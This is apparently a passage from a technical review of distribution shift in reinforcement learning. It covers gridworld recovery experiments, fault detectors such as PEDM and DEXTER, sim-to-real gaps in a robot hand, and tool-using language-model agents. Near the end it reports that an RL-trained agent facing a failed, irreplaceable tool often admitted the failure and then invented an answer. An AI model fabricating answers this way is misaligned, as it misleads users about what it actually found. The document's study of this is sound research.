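| Reward mechanism | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the goal | −0.1, −1 and +1 |

The next table compares the observation and transition changes. "Before" is the average success rate over the 50 episodes before the change, "average" covers the 150 episodes after it, and "end" is the rate at the end of training.

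| Method | Before | Observation change: average | Observation change: end | Transition change: average | Transition change: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| A2C | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| PPO | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

DQN recovered better from the moving obstacles than from any other change, but they harmed PPO most, and it hardly recovered. When the window was displaced, DQN's success rate fell to 0.17 at its lowest and A2C's to 0.33, while PPO's fell less and finished at 0.90. Rounding the action scores did the least harm on average across the three methods. The new starting side affected DQN longest, leaving its success rate at 0.48 at the end, but A2C returned to about its old level.

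Stored experience can't fully explain DQN's trouble with the window, because A2C also fell sharply and has no such memory. It may still contribute, since after the change DQN's memory is full of views that no longer mean the same thing.

The experiment does support the claim that the best method depends on what changed. PPO did better than DQN after the observation change and much worse after the transition change. Both methods faced the same change in each case, so we can compare them without a common scale for T and O. The evidence is still thin, because Wibowo and colleagues report wide variation between runs, and several of the differences between methods are small relative to it. A different version of the same change could also alter which method does better, as happened with PIE-G and SGQN in the easy and hard camera tests.

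The design cannot show whether changes in O or changes in T are worse in general. It changed each component once, by one amount, and there is no common scale for comparing a window moved by one cell with obstacles moved by one cell per step. Even a common scale would not be enough, because the three equal-sized shifts in the two-sided room produced quite different losses.

The displaced window is also an unusually mild sensor fault. Cells that leave the window at one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so the new view contains the same information in a different order. Like the mirrored camera, it leaves the best achievable result unchanged, and an agent that keeps learning can in principle recover completely. If the window hid half its cells, the agent would lose information, and further training might never restore the old success rate. Moving obstacles may make the task harder even for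 the best possible policy. The recovery figures therefore depend partly on which version of each fault the experimenters chose.

RobustRLlib (Chen et al., 2026) is in one respect better suited than the HalfCheetah noise tests to comparing changes in T with changes in O, because it has a separate category for action shift. Action noise would not have to stand in for a change in physics. But users still have to choose how large to make each change.

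### Measuring performance over time

Experimenters also have to choose when to measure the effect of a change. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* warns that single scores, and training curves that seem to settle at the best policy, can conceal overfitting or dependence on the experimental set-up. It recommends analysing performance as a time series while the agent acts, and measuring the causal impact of a shift, which is the difference between performance after the change and what it would have been without the change. In most fields the second quantity has to be estimated, but in a simulator experimenters can run the unchanged environment as well.

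In the gridworld, PPO was still learning when the observation window was displaced after episode 250. Its average success rate rose from 0.73 before the change to 0.76 after it, but PPO still did worse than it did without the change. DQN's average over all 400 episodes was 0.687 without the change and 0.479 with it. The first 250 episodes were the same in both cases, so the whole difference arose in the last 150, where it averaged about 0.55 per episode.

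Wibowo and colleagues combine several such measurements into a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec/H) × (1 − Δ_rec) × (1 − Z_end)]

Z_end is the success rate at the end. Z_final is the average after the change, adjusted towards the average before it. T_rec/H is the share of the period after the change that the agent took to recover (1 if it did not recover). Δ_rec is the agent's rise from its lowest point to the end. DQN scores 0.84 for the transition change and 0.53 for the observation change, while PPO scores 0.39 and 0.73.

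A deeper fall can improve the score, because a larger rebound reduces the penalty for slow recovery. Suppose two agents both have Z_final and Z_end equal to 0.6, and neither recovers. If one fell to 0.2 and the other only to 0.5, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.44. The change with the lowest score may also not be the most harmful one by simpler measures. DQN's score was lowest for the new starting side (0.45), but its average success rate was lowest after the observation change.

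Wibowo and colleagues also report an "immediate shift impact", meant to capture how well the old policy works before it has learned anything from the new conditions. This corresponds to the performance of a frozen policy, but the experiment barely measures it. Each success rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 0.02. The reported impacts all lie between −0.020 and 0.004. DQN's small impact of −0.016 for the observation change is what would result if four of the five runs replaced a success with a failure in their first episode after the change. Measuring the immediate harm properly would require stopping the learning at episode 250 and running the old policy for many episodes under each change.

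## Experiments that try to detect a change from the agent's data

Someone monitoring a deployed agent usually has only its log. A detector is a program that uses this log to estimate whether conditions still match those of training. It first receives recordings from the training environment, then scores each step of a new run, with higher scores indicating stronger evidence of a change. To test a detector, researchers introduce a fault partway through a run and label every later step as anomalous.

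These experiments usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a random anomalous step a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In use, a detector also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and even with a high AUROC it may not be possible to find a good threshold without examples of the fault.

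No detector can find every change, because mirroring the camera can leave the probability of every log unchanged. The experiments below involve changes that alter these probabilities.

### Predicting the next observation

Many detectors learn a model of normal behaviour and measure how badly it predicts. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, recorded 10,000 normal runs in each of seven simulated tasks. They trained an ensemble of five recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier observations, to predict each reading from the readings before it. The networks sample their predictions from a range of possible values, so they can represent random variation. To predict several steps ahead, a network treats its own sample as the next observation and predicts again. The score is the average absolute difference between the sampled predictions and the actual observation.

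Predicting 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead worked about equally well on average across all faults. Predicting further ahead helped with a slowly drifting sensor, whose error hardly grows from one step to the next.

Danesh and Fern turned scores into alarms with the cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. CUSUM keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level. Suppose scores average 0.50 in normal conditions and 0.55 after a fault. Individual scores may not stand out, but the total grows by about 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 1 after about 20 steps.

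Danesh and Fern's benchmark has four sensor faults (random noise, readings stuck at zero, wrong calibration and drift) and four changes to the dynamics (wind from either side, altered gravity and altered body parts). Haider's group is therefore wrong to claim that Danesh and Fern only added noise to observations. Danesh and Fern's term "out-of-distribution dynamics" accurately describes at least the four changes to the dynamics.

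In all seven tasks, the changes in dynamics reduced the average return more than the sensor faults did. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the changes in dynamics reduced it by about 43% and the sensor faults by about 29%. The HalfCheetah noise tests gave the opposite ranking, and neither ranking is general. Danesh and Fern chose faults that would not make the policy fail immediately, and their sensor faults affected at most a fifth of the readings.

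### PEDM: predicting the outcome of each action

Haider and colleagues built their 2023 detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), to detect changes in transitions. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained policy in the training environment and record each state, action and next state. Haider and colleagues used 50 episodes.
2. Train five neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network gives a mean and a variance for every feature of the state, and each learns from a different random resample of the data.
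3. At test, draw 200 predictions from each network after every action.
4. Compare all 1,000 predictions with the state that actually follows. The smallest mean squared error is the score.

The variances represent randomness in the environment, and differences between the networks represent a lack of data. The score is the smallest error, so a step counts as normal if even one prediction is close.

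Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on five kinds of change: heavier bodies, an external force, and actions that were scaled, offset or noisy. Minor changes altered the original values by about 1% and severe ones by up to 100%.

| | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor changes: effect on reward | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Minor changes: AUROC | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
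| Severe changes: effect on reward | 2% | 15% | 9% | 12% |
| Severe changes: AUROC | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

PEDM was close to guessing on the minor changes and did well on the severe ones. Danesh and Fern's recurrent detector scored only 0.42 to 0.67 on the severe changes, probably in part because it does not receive the agent's actions. In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the policy corrected even strong disturbances, so the states still resembled those in training and only the effect of each action was unusual. A simpler method measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and adding actions to it raised its Cartpole score from 0.49 to 0.65. On HalfCheetah, the simpler method did as well as PEDM.

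### Why an alarm does not identify the fault

PEDM also detects sensor faults, although it was designed to detect changes in dynamics. On Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, it scored at least 0.99 for random noise, 0.87 to 1.00 for readings stuck at zero and 0.89 to 1.00 for wrong calibration. Its scores varied most for sensor drift, from 0.57 on Cartpole to 1.00 on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum.

The "state" PEDM receives is whatever the sensors report, so a faulty sensor can corrupt the reading PEDM predicts from, the reading it compares with its prediction, or both. The prediction can then differ from the reading even if the world still responds to actions as it did in training.

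In the two-sided room, one-step prediction can fail to distinguish the two causes. With the worse camera, the probability that "stay" leads from one "left" reading to another falls from 0.89 to 0.54. It also falls to 0.54 if the camera is unchanged but "stay" moves the robot to the other side with probability 0.45. A detector that checks only this prediction will find the same error in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from its alarm whether to repair the camera or the floor.

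### DEXTER: patterns over several steps

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to detect faults that develop over time, such as a smudge on a lens, which one-step predictions may miss. It computes many statistics for each sensor from the last ten observations, including averages, peaks and correlations between readings at different times. It passes these to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the training data. An unusual point takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so it gets a higher anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores over all sensors. A second version, DEXTER+C, adds them up over time with CUSUM.

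To test it, they trained policies in environments that already contained random noise. Partway through a test run, they made the noise correlated over time without changing its overall strength. In one-step correlation, each noise value depends on the one before it, while in two-step correlation it depends only on the value two steps earlier. The table gives the range of AUROC over three noise levels.

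| Task and location of the noise | PEDM, one-step | DEXTER, one-step | PEDM, two-step | DEXTER, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, observations | 0.55–0.60 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Cartpole, states | 0.59–0.66 | 0.73–0.88 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.73–0.80 |
| Acrobot, observations | 0.50–0.57 | 0.74–0.99 | 0.53–0.54 | 0.71–0.95 |
| Reacher, observations | 0.81–0.87 | 0.67–0.97 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.60–0.63 |
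| Reacher, states | 0.51–0.55 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.62–0.70 |

PEDM's results on Reacher, a simulated arm, illustrate the limits of one-step prediction. When noise values two steps apart were correlated but neighbouring values were not, each pair of successive observations looked almost the same as in training, and PEDM scored no better than chance. It did well when neighbouring values were correlated.

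These experiments come closer than most to putting observation noise and state noise on a common scale. Nasvytis and colleagues set the three levels by how much the noise reduced the reward of agents trained with it (about 1%, 25% and 50%). On Cartpole, DEXTER detected the new correlation better in observations than in states at every level. On Reacher, this was true of one-step correlation but not two-step correlation. However, the levels measure the harm from the noise itself, not from the correlation that DEXTER had to detect.

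DEXTER's results on the changes in dynamics from Haider's group are harder to interpret. On Cartpole, its reported AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76 for minor changes but only 0.55 to 0.71 for severe ones, as if small changes were easier to detect. An appendix states that these figures are the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which may explain the pattern. Under this method, a detector that wrongly ranks normal steps above anomalous ones three times out of four still gets 0.75.

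Haider and colleagues had found such reversed rankings. A Cartpole episode begins with a short unsteady phase. This phase is rare in the data, so it looks more unusual than the steps after a minor fault. Their isolation forest scored 0.23 on minor Cartpole changes, which would become 0.77 under the other paper's convention. DEXTER may have been responding partly to how much of the episode had passed.

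DEXTER+C raised alarms after an average of 42 to 54 steps for the minor changes in Cartpole and Reacher, which is some evidence that it detected the changes. But the published algorithm sets its threshold using a running total that can fall below zero, whereas the total at test resets to zero whenever it would become negative. For the same scores, the test total is therefore never lower than the total used to set the threshold, so false alarms could exceed the intended 1% of episodes.

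The large set of statistics may not be necessary. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) kept only the average of the recent readings and the similarity of the latest reading to the others. They report accuracy about five percentage points higher than strong competing methods, with about one six-hundredth of the computation. They conclude that many kinds of anomaly affect the same few statistics. This makes anomalies easier to detect, but it also suggests that detecting one will reveal little about its cause.

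### Nine faults in a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. One detector is a version of PEDM. The others use summaries of recent readings, an estimate of how common each state was in training, distance from the training average, reconstruction error, disagreement between models, CUSUM, and the speed at which similar trajectories separate. Mittag and colleagues trained each detector on 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs per fault, with the fault starting at step 166 of 500.

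They added sensor faults to recordings of normal runs, so every detector received the same altered data. They ran faults in the engines or dynamics live, because a recording edited to show a stuck engine would still show the spacecraft flying as if the engine worked. In a live run, the fault changes where the spacecraft goes, and the policy responds to its new position.

| Fault | How added | Best detector | AUROC | Average steps until its alarm |
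|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on readings | Afterwards | Summaries of recent readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Some readings set to zero | Afterwards | Summaries of recent readings | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Afterwards | Summaries of recent readings | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted and more variable | Afterwards | How common the state is | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings delayed | Afterwards | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
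| Engine stuck on one action | Live | How common the state is | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement enlarged | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Most of the sensor faults were almost perfectly detectable and the changes in dynamics were harder to detect, but this does not show that changes in O are easier to detect in general. Delayed readings were among the hardest faults, because each delayed reading is a normal one that arrives at the wrong time. Detection also depends on the size of the fault. When Mittag and colleagues multiplied each movement by 1.15 instead of 2.2, PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.608.

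Adding sensor faults after the data is recorded also makes the comparison uneven, because the policy never receives the corrupted readings and acts as if its sensors were fine. This could represent a fault in the monitor's data feed, but not in the sensors that guide the agent. In the two-sided room, corrupting a finished log would produce steps in which the robot appears to see "right" and stay, which the trained policy never does. A detector could use this mismatch to spot the fault, but a real camera fault would not produce it. Danesh and Fern instead sent the corrupted readings to the policy.

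The low score for the last fault may be partly due to the labels. Every step after the fault begins counts as anomalous, even when the main engine is off and the spacecraft moves normally. Suppose the engine fires on 27% of these steps, and a detector ranks those perfectly but does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64, which is close to PEDM's result.

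The detector that works best on a fault is a poor guide to the fault's cause. PEDM, a model of transitions, did best on delayed readings, while a measure of how common each state is did best on the stuck engine. Mittag and colleagues warn that the second result does not mean the detector has identified the engine as the cause. The fault soon takes the spacecraft into unusual states, and the detector responds to those states.

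PEDM also shows that a detector can rank steps well without raising useful alarms. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it gave to held-out normal data. Few scores after a fault exceeded this threshold, so for several faults PEDM hardly ever raised an alarm in time. Runs without an alarm count as a delay of 334 steps, the longest possible. For enlarged movements, the summaries of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM, at 0.899, but raised the alarm after about 27 steps.

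Some scores also change during an episode when nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues checked this by labelling the later part of normal runs as anomalous. The detector based on separating trajectories reached an AUROC of 0.81 with no fault present. They therefore compared each score after a fault with the score from a normal run at the same time step. This reduced that detector's average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, but PEDM's only from 0.94 to 0.87. The figures in the table use this comparison, but they come from one task and one trained policy.

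### A guarantee and its assumptions

Prashant and colleagues wanted a detector with a guaranteed rate of correct detections. They trained five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state into a short code and then reconstruct it from that code and the current state. The networks should reconstruct the next state well for transitions that were common in training and badly for unfamiliar ones.

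The detector collects reconstruction errors from further runs in the training environment and sorts them from smallest to largest. The user chooses a number δ between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the error that fraction of the way up the list. At test, the detector reports a change if all five errors are at or above the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, so with δ = 0.05 the detector would detect 95% of changes.

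But the threshold depends only on data from the training environment, so calibration controls only the rate of false alarms, which is about 5% when δ = 0.05. A guarantee about changed environments needs a further assumption, such as that a change never makes errors smaller. This assumption can fail, since a jammed robot that stays in one place may be easier to predict than a working one. A mirrored camera may leave the errors unchanged.

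Even if the assumption holds, a single network's threshold would have to flag about 95% of normal transitions to detect 95% of changed ones. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high true positive rate brings a high false positive rate, and use five networks to reduce false alarms. But requiring all five to agree can also reduce correct detections. If the errors were independent and a change left their distribution the same, all five would exceed the threshold only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

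The calibration data must also be plentiful and representative of training. Successive steps of a run are not independent, so a long recording may contain less information than the same number of independent steps.

The detector's measured performance does not depend on the guarantee. In four simulated tasks, it scored 0.73 to 0.81 on altered environments, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER. When the change was a random disturbance of the agent's actions, DEXTER did better than the new detector in three of the four tasks. The new detector also scored 0.77 to 0.94 at recognising unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment. Such states count as a shift only under the broader definition of Prashant and colleagues.

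### Whether a harmless change should count

All these scores depend on what the researchers label as a change. Haider and colleagues want an alarm only for changes that disturb the policy. They therefore consider it tolerable that PEDM missed minor changes, since those hardly affected the reward. In a test that applied increasing force to Reacher's arm, PEDM detected the force well before the reward had fallen much.

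This position makes practical sense. No real environment matches its simulator exactly, so a detector that reported every difference would raise alarms constantly, and operators would learn to ignore them.

However, in the group's own results, more harmful changes were not always easier to detect. Severe changes to Cartpole reduced the reward by only 2%, yet PEDM scored 0.96 on them. PEDM perfectly detected sensor drift on Acrobot, which did no measurable harm, but scored 0.57 on sensor drift on Cartpole, which reduced the reward by about 6%. Haider and colleagues accept that an MDP could in theory change drastically without affecting the reward, but they exclude such cases from their study.

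Those cases matter for safety because a policy may compensate for a worn motor until the motor fails, and a warning is most useful before then. Danesh and Fern excluded faults that caused immediate failure because they wanted to test whether a detector could warn of a disaster before it happened. Nasvytis and colleagues add that a small, persistent disturbance can put dangerous strain on a robot over time.

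Average reward can also hide an increase in rare accidents. Suppose a change makes crashes a hundred times more common, from 1 in 10,000 episodes to 1 in 100, and a crash loses the whole episode's reward. The average reward falls by only about 1%, the same as the largest loss from Haider's minor changes.

If a change counts as a shift only when it harms the agent, the label also depends on the policy. The same heavier arm could count as a shift for one controller and not for another, and retraining the controller could remove the shift without changing the arm. Changes that help the agent would not count at all. Nasvytis and colleagues found that adding noise to Acrobot's states tended to increase the reward. They left that test out because they had defined their noise levels by how much reward the agent lost, even though the noise did change the dynamics.

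One could instead monitor for failure directly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. Such a monitor suits someone who mainly wants to stop a failing robot, but it may not reveal a worn part while the robot is still succeeding.

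It seems better to label a change by what the experimenters altered and to report the harm separately. Researchers could then measure how often a detector misses harmful changes and how often it raises alarms about harmless ones. An operator could still choose to ignore small changes, depending on how harmful false alarms and accidents are in a particular job, but that choice would not be part of the definition of a shift.

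## Evidence from robots and deployed agents

In simulator experiments, the experimenters make the change themselves. When a robot moves from a simulator to the physical world, however, T and O usually both change, and nobody has a full list of the differences. Engineers can measure how much worse the robot performs, but they need further tests to attribute the drop to T or O. Those tests depend on which parts of the robot the engineers already trust.

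### The sim-to-real gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, model the simulator and the real world as two POMDPs. They call the difference between them the reality gap, which many roboticists call the sim-to-real gap, and divide it mainly into two parts:

- Dynamics gap: the average of D(T_sim(·|s,a), T_real(·|s,a)) over states and actions
- Perception gap: the average of D(O_sim(·|s), O_real(·|s)) over states

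D is some measure of the difference between two distributions. Both gaps are averages over the situations the robot meets in the real world, so they depend on its policy.

The performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that this gap can be small even if the simulator is inexact, provided the policy tolerates the differences. A policy that fails equally badly in both has a gap of zero, so minimising the gap, which they describe as the goal of sim-to-real work, can't be the whole goal.

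The causes they list include objects that bend and slip in ways simulators simplify, batteries whose voltage drops under load and weakens the motors, and depth sensors that lose readings at the edges of objects. They put motors and communication links in separate categories, although the formal definition has only two parts. *Physical AI* (2026) adds a distribution gap, where training omits objects or starting positions that the robot later meets, and an objective gap, where success in the simulator would not count as success in reality. For example, a simulator may accept a part that reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture.

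### A robot hand trained in simulation

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) separately tested different ways of preparing a policy for the real world. The OpenAI team trained a policy with PPO entirely in simulation, then ran it on a real five-fingered hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and either this system or three ordinary cameras tracked the block.

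The group used domain randomisation, training the policy in many randomly varied simulators so that it would not depend on the details of any one. They varied physical quantities such as friction and mass, and added observation noise and "unmodeled effects". They then trained more policies without some of these variations and ran each policy ten times on the real hand.

| Left out of training | Block tracked by | Mean targets reached | Median | Range |
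|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Motion capture | 18.8 | 13 | 1–50 |
| Observation noise | Motion capture | 15.1 | 8.5 | 1–45 |
| Physics randomisation | Motion capture | 3.5 | 2 | 1–7 |
| Unmodeled effects | Motion capture | 3.5 | 2 | 0–16 |
| All of these | Motion capture | 1.1 | 0 | 0–6 |
| Nothing | Cameras | 15.2 | 11.5 | 1–46 |
| Observation noise | Cameras | 5.9 | 3.5 | 0–20 |

Physics randomisation clearly helped, even with so few trials. The full policy reached more than 7 targets in six out of ten trials, while the policy trained without physics randomisation never did.

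The evidence on observation noise is weaker. With motion capture, leaving out the noise lowered the mean by 3.7, but the standard error of that difference is about 7. With cameras, the mean fell by 9.3, with a standard error of about 5. Andrychowicz and colleagues plausibly attribute the contrast to motion capture having very little noise. Its rated accuracy is about 0.02 millimetres, while the network that located the block from real camera images was wrong by about 9 millimetres and 5 degrees on average. The standard errors cover only variation between trials of one trained policy per condition, so another training run might have given different results.

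The table measures the value of each kind of randomisation, not the sizes of the two gaps, because leaving out a randomisation changes the training and not the real hand. The designers had also kept the perception gap small by withholding sensors that were hard to simulate, such as the fingertip touch sensors, which respond to air pressure and temperature as well as to contact. The "unmodeled effects" include changes to both the dynamics (slack in the motors, delayed actions and random forces on the block) and the observations (tracking markers that temporarily disappear).

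### How much of the loss belongs to each gap

The same study also ran its fully randomised policies in simulation, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the mean number of targets reached.

| Source of the block's position | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own values or motion capture | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Cameras | 30.0 | 15.2 |

The mean falls by 28.2 from the top left to the bottom right. If we move to the real hand first, that lowers the mean by 24.6, and switching to cameras lowers it by only another 3.6. Dynamics then seem to account for about 87% of the loss, if we treat motion capture as nearly perfect. If we switch to cameras first, that lowers the mean by 13.4, and moving to the real hand lowers it by another 14.8. Dynamics then account for at most 52% of the loss, and probably less, because the network also located the block less accurately in real images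 than in simulated ones.

Neither order is more correct than the other. A poor estimate of the block's position does less harm when the hand is already about to drop the block for mechanical reasons, so the two losses are not additive. Even perfect measurements would not give a single value for "the share of the failure due to T". The group also ran few trials, some of them at different times.

Real hardware also changes during testing. The robot often broke, and repairs altered it, so the group interleaved trials of the five motion-capture policies in the first table. Some failures came from details nobody had thought to simulate, such as a screw hole that caught the edge of the block.

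The most common failure was dropping the block while the wrist tilted down. With the wrist joint locked, a retrained policy averaged 26.4 targets on the real hand instead of 18.8, although its average in simulation hardly changed (44.2 instead of 43.4). This suggests that something about the moving wrist differed between the simulator and the real hand. The engineers could avoid the problem by locking the joint, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cause was wear, slack, the load on the joint or errors in tracking a tilted hand.

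### Delay, motor lag and calibration error

There is no agreement on whether some faults are changes in dynamics or in observations. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) puts calibration in the perception gap and controller timing in what it calls the action-dynamics gap. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) instead puts calibration and controller frequency together under the robot's interaction with its environment. *Fail2Progress* (2025), a study of robots that learn from failed attempts, lists delay under a separate heading for mismatched controllers. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues describes delays in sensors, motors and communication links.

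The two-sided room shows why it is hard to tell whether a delay is in the observations or the dynamics. Whether the camera shows the robot's side one step late or the motor carries out each command one step late, the effect of a command appears one reading later than it did in training. Apart from the first step or so, the robot's log has the same probabilities under both faults, and a frozen policy earns the same long-run reward. The difference matters only to whoever has to replace the faulty part, who needs a second instrument, such as another camera with its own clock, to identify it.

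Real motors also take time to build up force, but in most simulators they respond instantly. This lag, like a motor that sometimes reverses its commands, changes T only if the action is defined as the command rather than the motor's output.

A sensor calibration error can change the transition dynamics (T) without changing the policy's observations (O). The robot hand has magnetic sensors that measure its joint angles. The policy never receives these readings, but the low-level controller uses them to stop a finger once it has moved far enough. If a sensor exaggerated every movement by 10%, the controller would stop the finger early, and a command to move 10 degrees would move it about 9. The policy's observations would be as accurate as before, but its commands would have a different effect. If the policy did receive the joint angles, the same fault would change both T and O.

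### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Engineers try to settle such questions with system identification, estimating a simulator's parameters from recordings of the real system. *Physical AI* recommends sending identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses. Because the commands are fixed in advance, a sensor error can't lead the policy to choose different ones, but it can still distort the measured response.

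Andrychowicz and colleagues fitted their simulator to the real robot hand. They moved each finger to its limits and back and forth for a few minutes in total, then replayed the commands in the simulator. They adjusted one parameter at a time to bring the simulated joint angles after one second as close as possible to the real ones. They fitted 264 parameters this way, including the damping and stiffness of each joint and the slack in each motor. They had already calibrated the joint sensors against the motion-capture system, so confidence in the fitted values depends on that system's accuracy.

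The fitted values are the best ones for a particular simulator, and they may not describe the real hand. Tendons move the real fingers, but the simulator applied force directly to the joints. Tendon friction therefore had to be represented by another parameter, perhaps as extra damping in a joint. An engineer who took the fitted damping for the joint's real damping could repair the wrong part.

Similarly, when the robot in the two-sided room always tries to switch sides, a less reliable switch action and a less accurate camera can make successive readings agree equally often. Engineers who fit only that frequency will attribute the change to whichever part their simulator lets them adjust. Longer patterns in the readings would distinguish these two explanations, but the log could not distinguish a late camera from a late motor, however much data it contained. The hand's simulator modeled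 delays from the network and the policy's own computation as delayed actions, so the delays had been assigned to the actions before any fitting began.

When no parameter setting fits well, engineers can train a second model to correct the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe some methods that correct the predicted state and others that alter the action before the simulator receives it. Both can make the simulator more accurate even if no one knows what caused the error.

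### Language-model agents whose tools change

Language-model agents face similar changes when an online service alters its output or stops working. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions about places in Beijing using twelve tools that look up details such as coordinates or calculate distances and ticket prices. They used a local copy of an online service because live ones change and fail unpredictably. Their results are therefore less noisy than field evidence, but they come from a single model far weaker than current ones.

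After training by RL, the agent answered 91% of 880 test questions correctly under the original conditions. It answered 90% correctly when the tools returned plain text instead of structured data, and 92% when a new discount rule applied to adult tickets. But when the tools had to be called in reverse order, accuracy fell to 44%. Lv and colleagues had stated the new rule and the new order in the agent's instructions, so the agent didn't have to discover them. Between steps 40 and 280 of training, accuracy rose from 54% to 91% under the original conditions, but only from 37% to 44% with the reversed order.

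Another set of tests disabled one tool at a time while a replacement was available. The table gives the agent's accuracy on all 880 questions.

| Response of the original tool | Distance tool | Coordinates tool | Adult price tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal result | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Nothing | 69% | 68% | 50% |
| Error message | 73% | 76% | 54% |
| Error message that names the replacement | 89% | 90% | 89% |

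The tool was equally useless in the last three rows, and only the message differed. Plain error messages helped only a little, even though the agent had seen basic error codes in training. A message that named the replacement removed the loss entirely. The harm from a broken tool therefore depended almost entirely on what the agent could observe about it.

It is less clear which probabilities changed. These tools only look things up or calculate, so no call alters the database. If the state is the database, a lookup that returns nothing is a change in O, provided the POMDP lets observations depend on the last action as well. If the state also includes the tool's latest result, it is a change in T. Lv and colleagues class failed tools as observation shifts but a changed pricing rule as a shift in the action space, although both alter what the same call returns. The distinction would be clearer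 for a tool that books tickets or deletes files, because its failure would leave the world in a different state than its success.

When a necessary tool failed and had no replacement, the RL-trained agent often acknowledged the failure and then invented an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every question could be answered. If they are right, the agent observed the change correctly but had never been rewarded in training for stopping.

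Exposure to failures during training can help, as randomisation helped the robot hand, but too many failures can reduce performance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained agents with tools that sometimes failed and tested them with reliable ones. Failure rates of up to 5% in training made little difference, but at higher rates the final success rate dropped significantly. Frequent failures also slowed learning, so the drop can't be attributed solely to the difference between training and test.

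The benefit may also be narrow. Lv and colleagues trained agents by imitation instead of RL and added faulty tool responses to the training examples. When a necessary tool had failed permanently, agents trained without faulty responses declined to answer 0.2% of the time. Training on failures that agents could work around raised this rate only to 1.7%, while training on permanent failures raised it to 99.2%. With redirected tools, however, accuracy fell by only 3 points after training on failures that agents could work around, but by 37 points after training on permanent failures.
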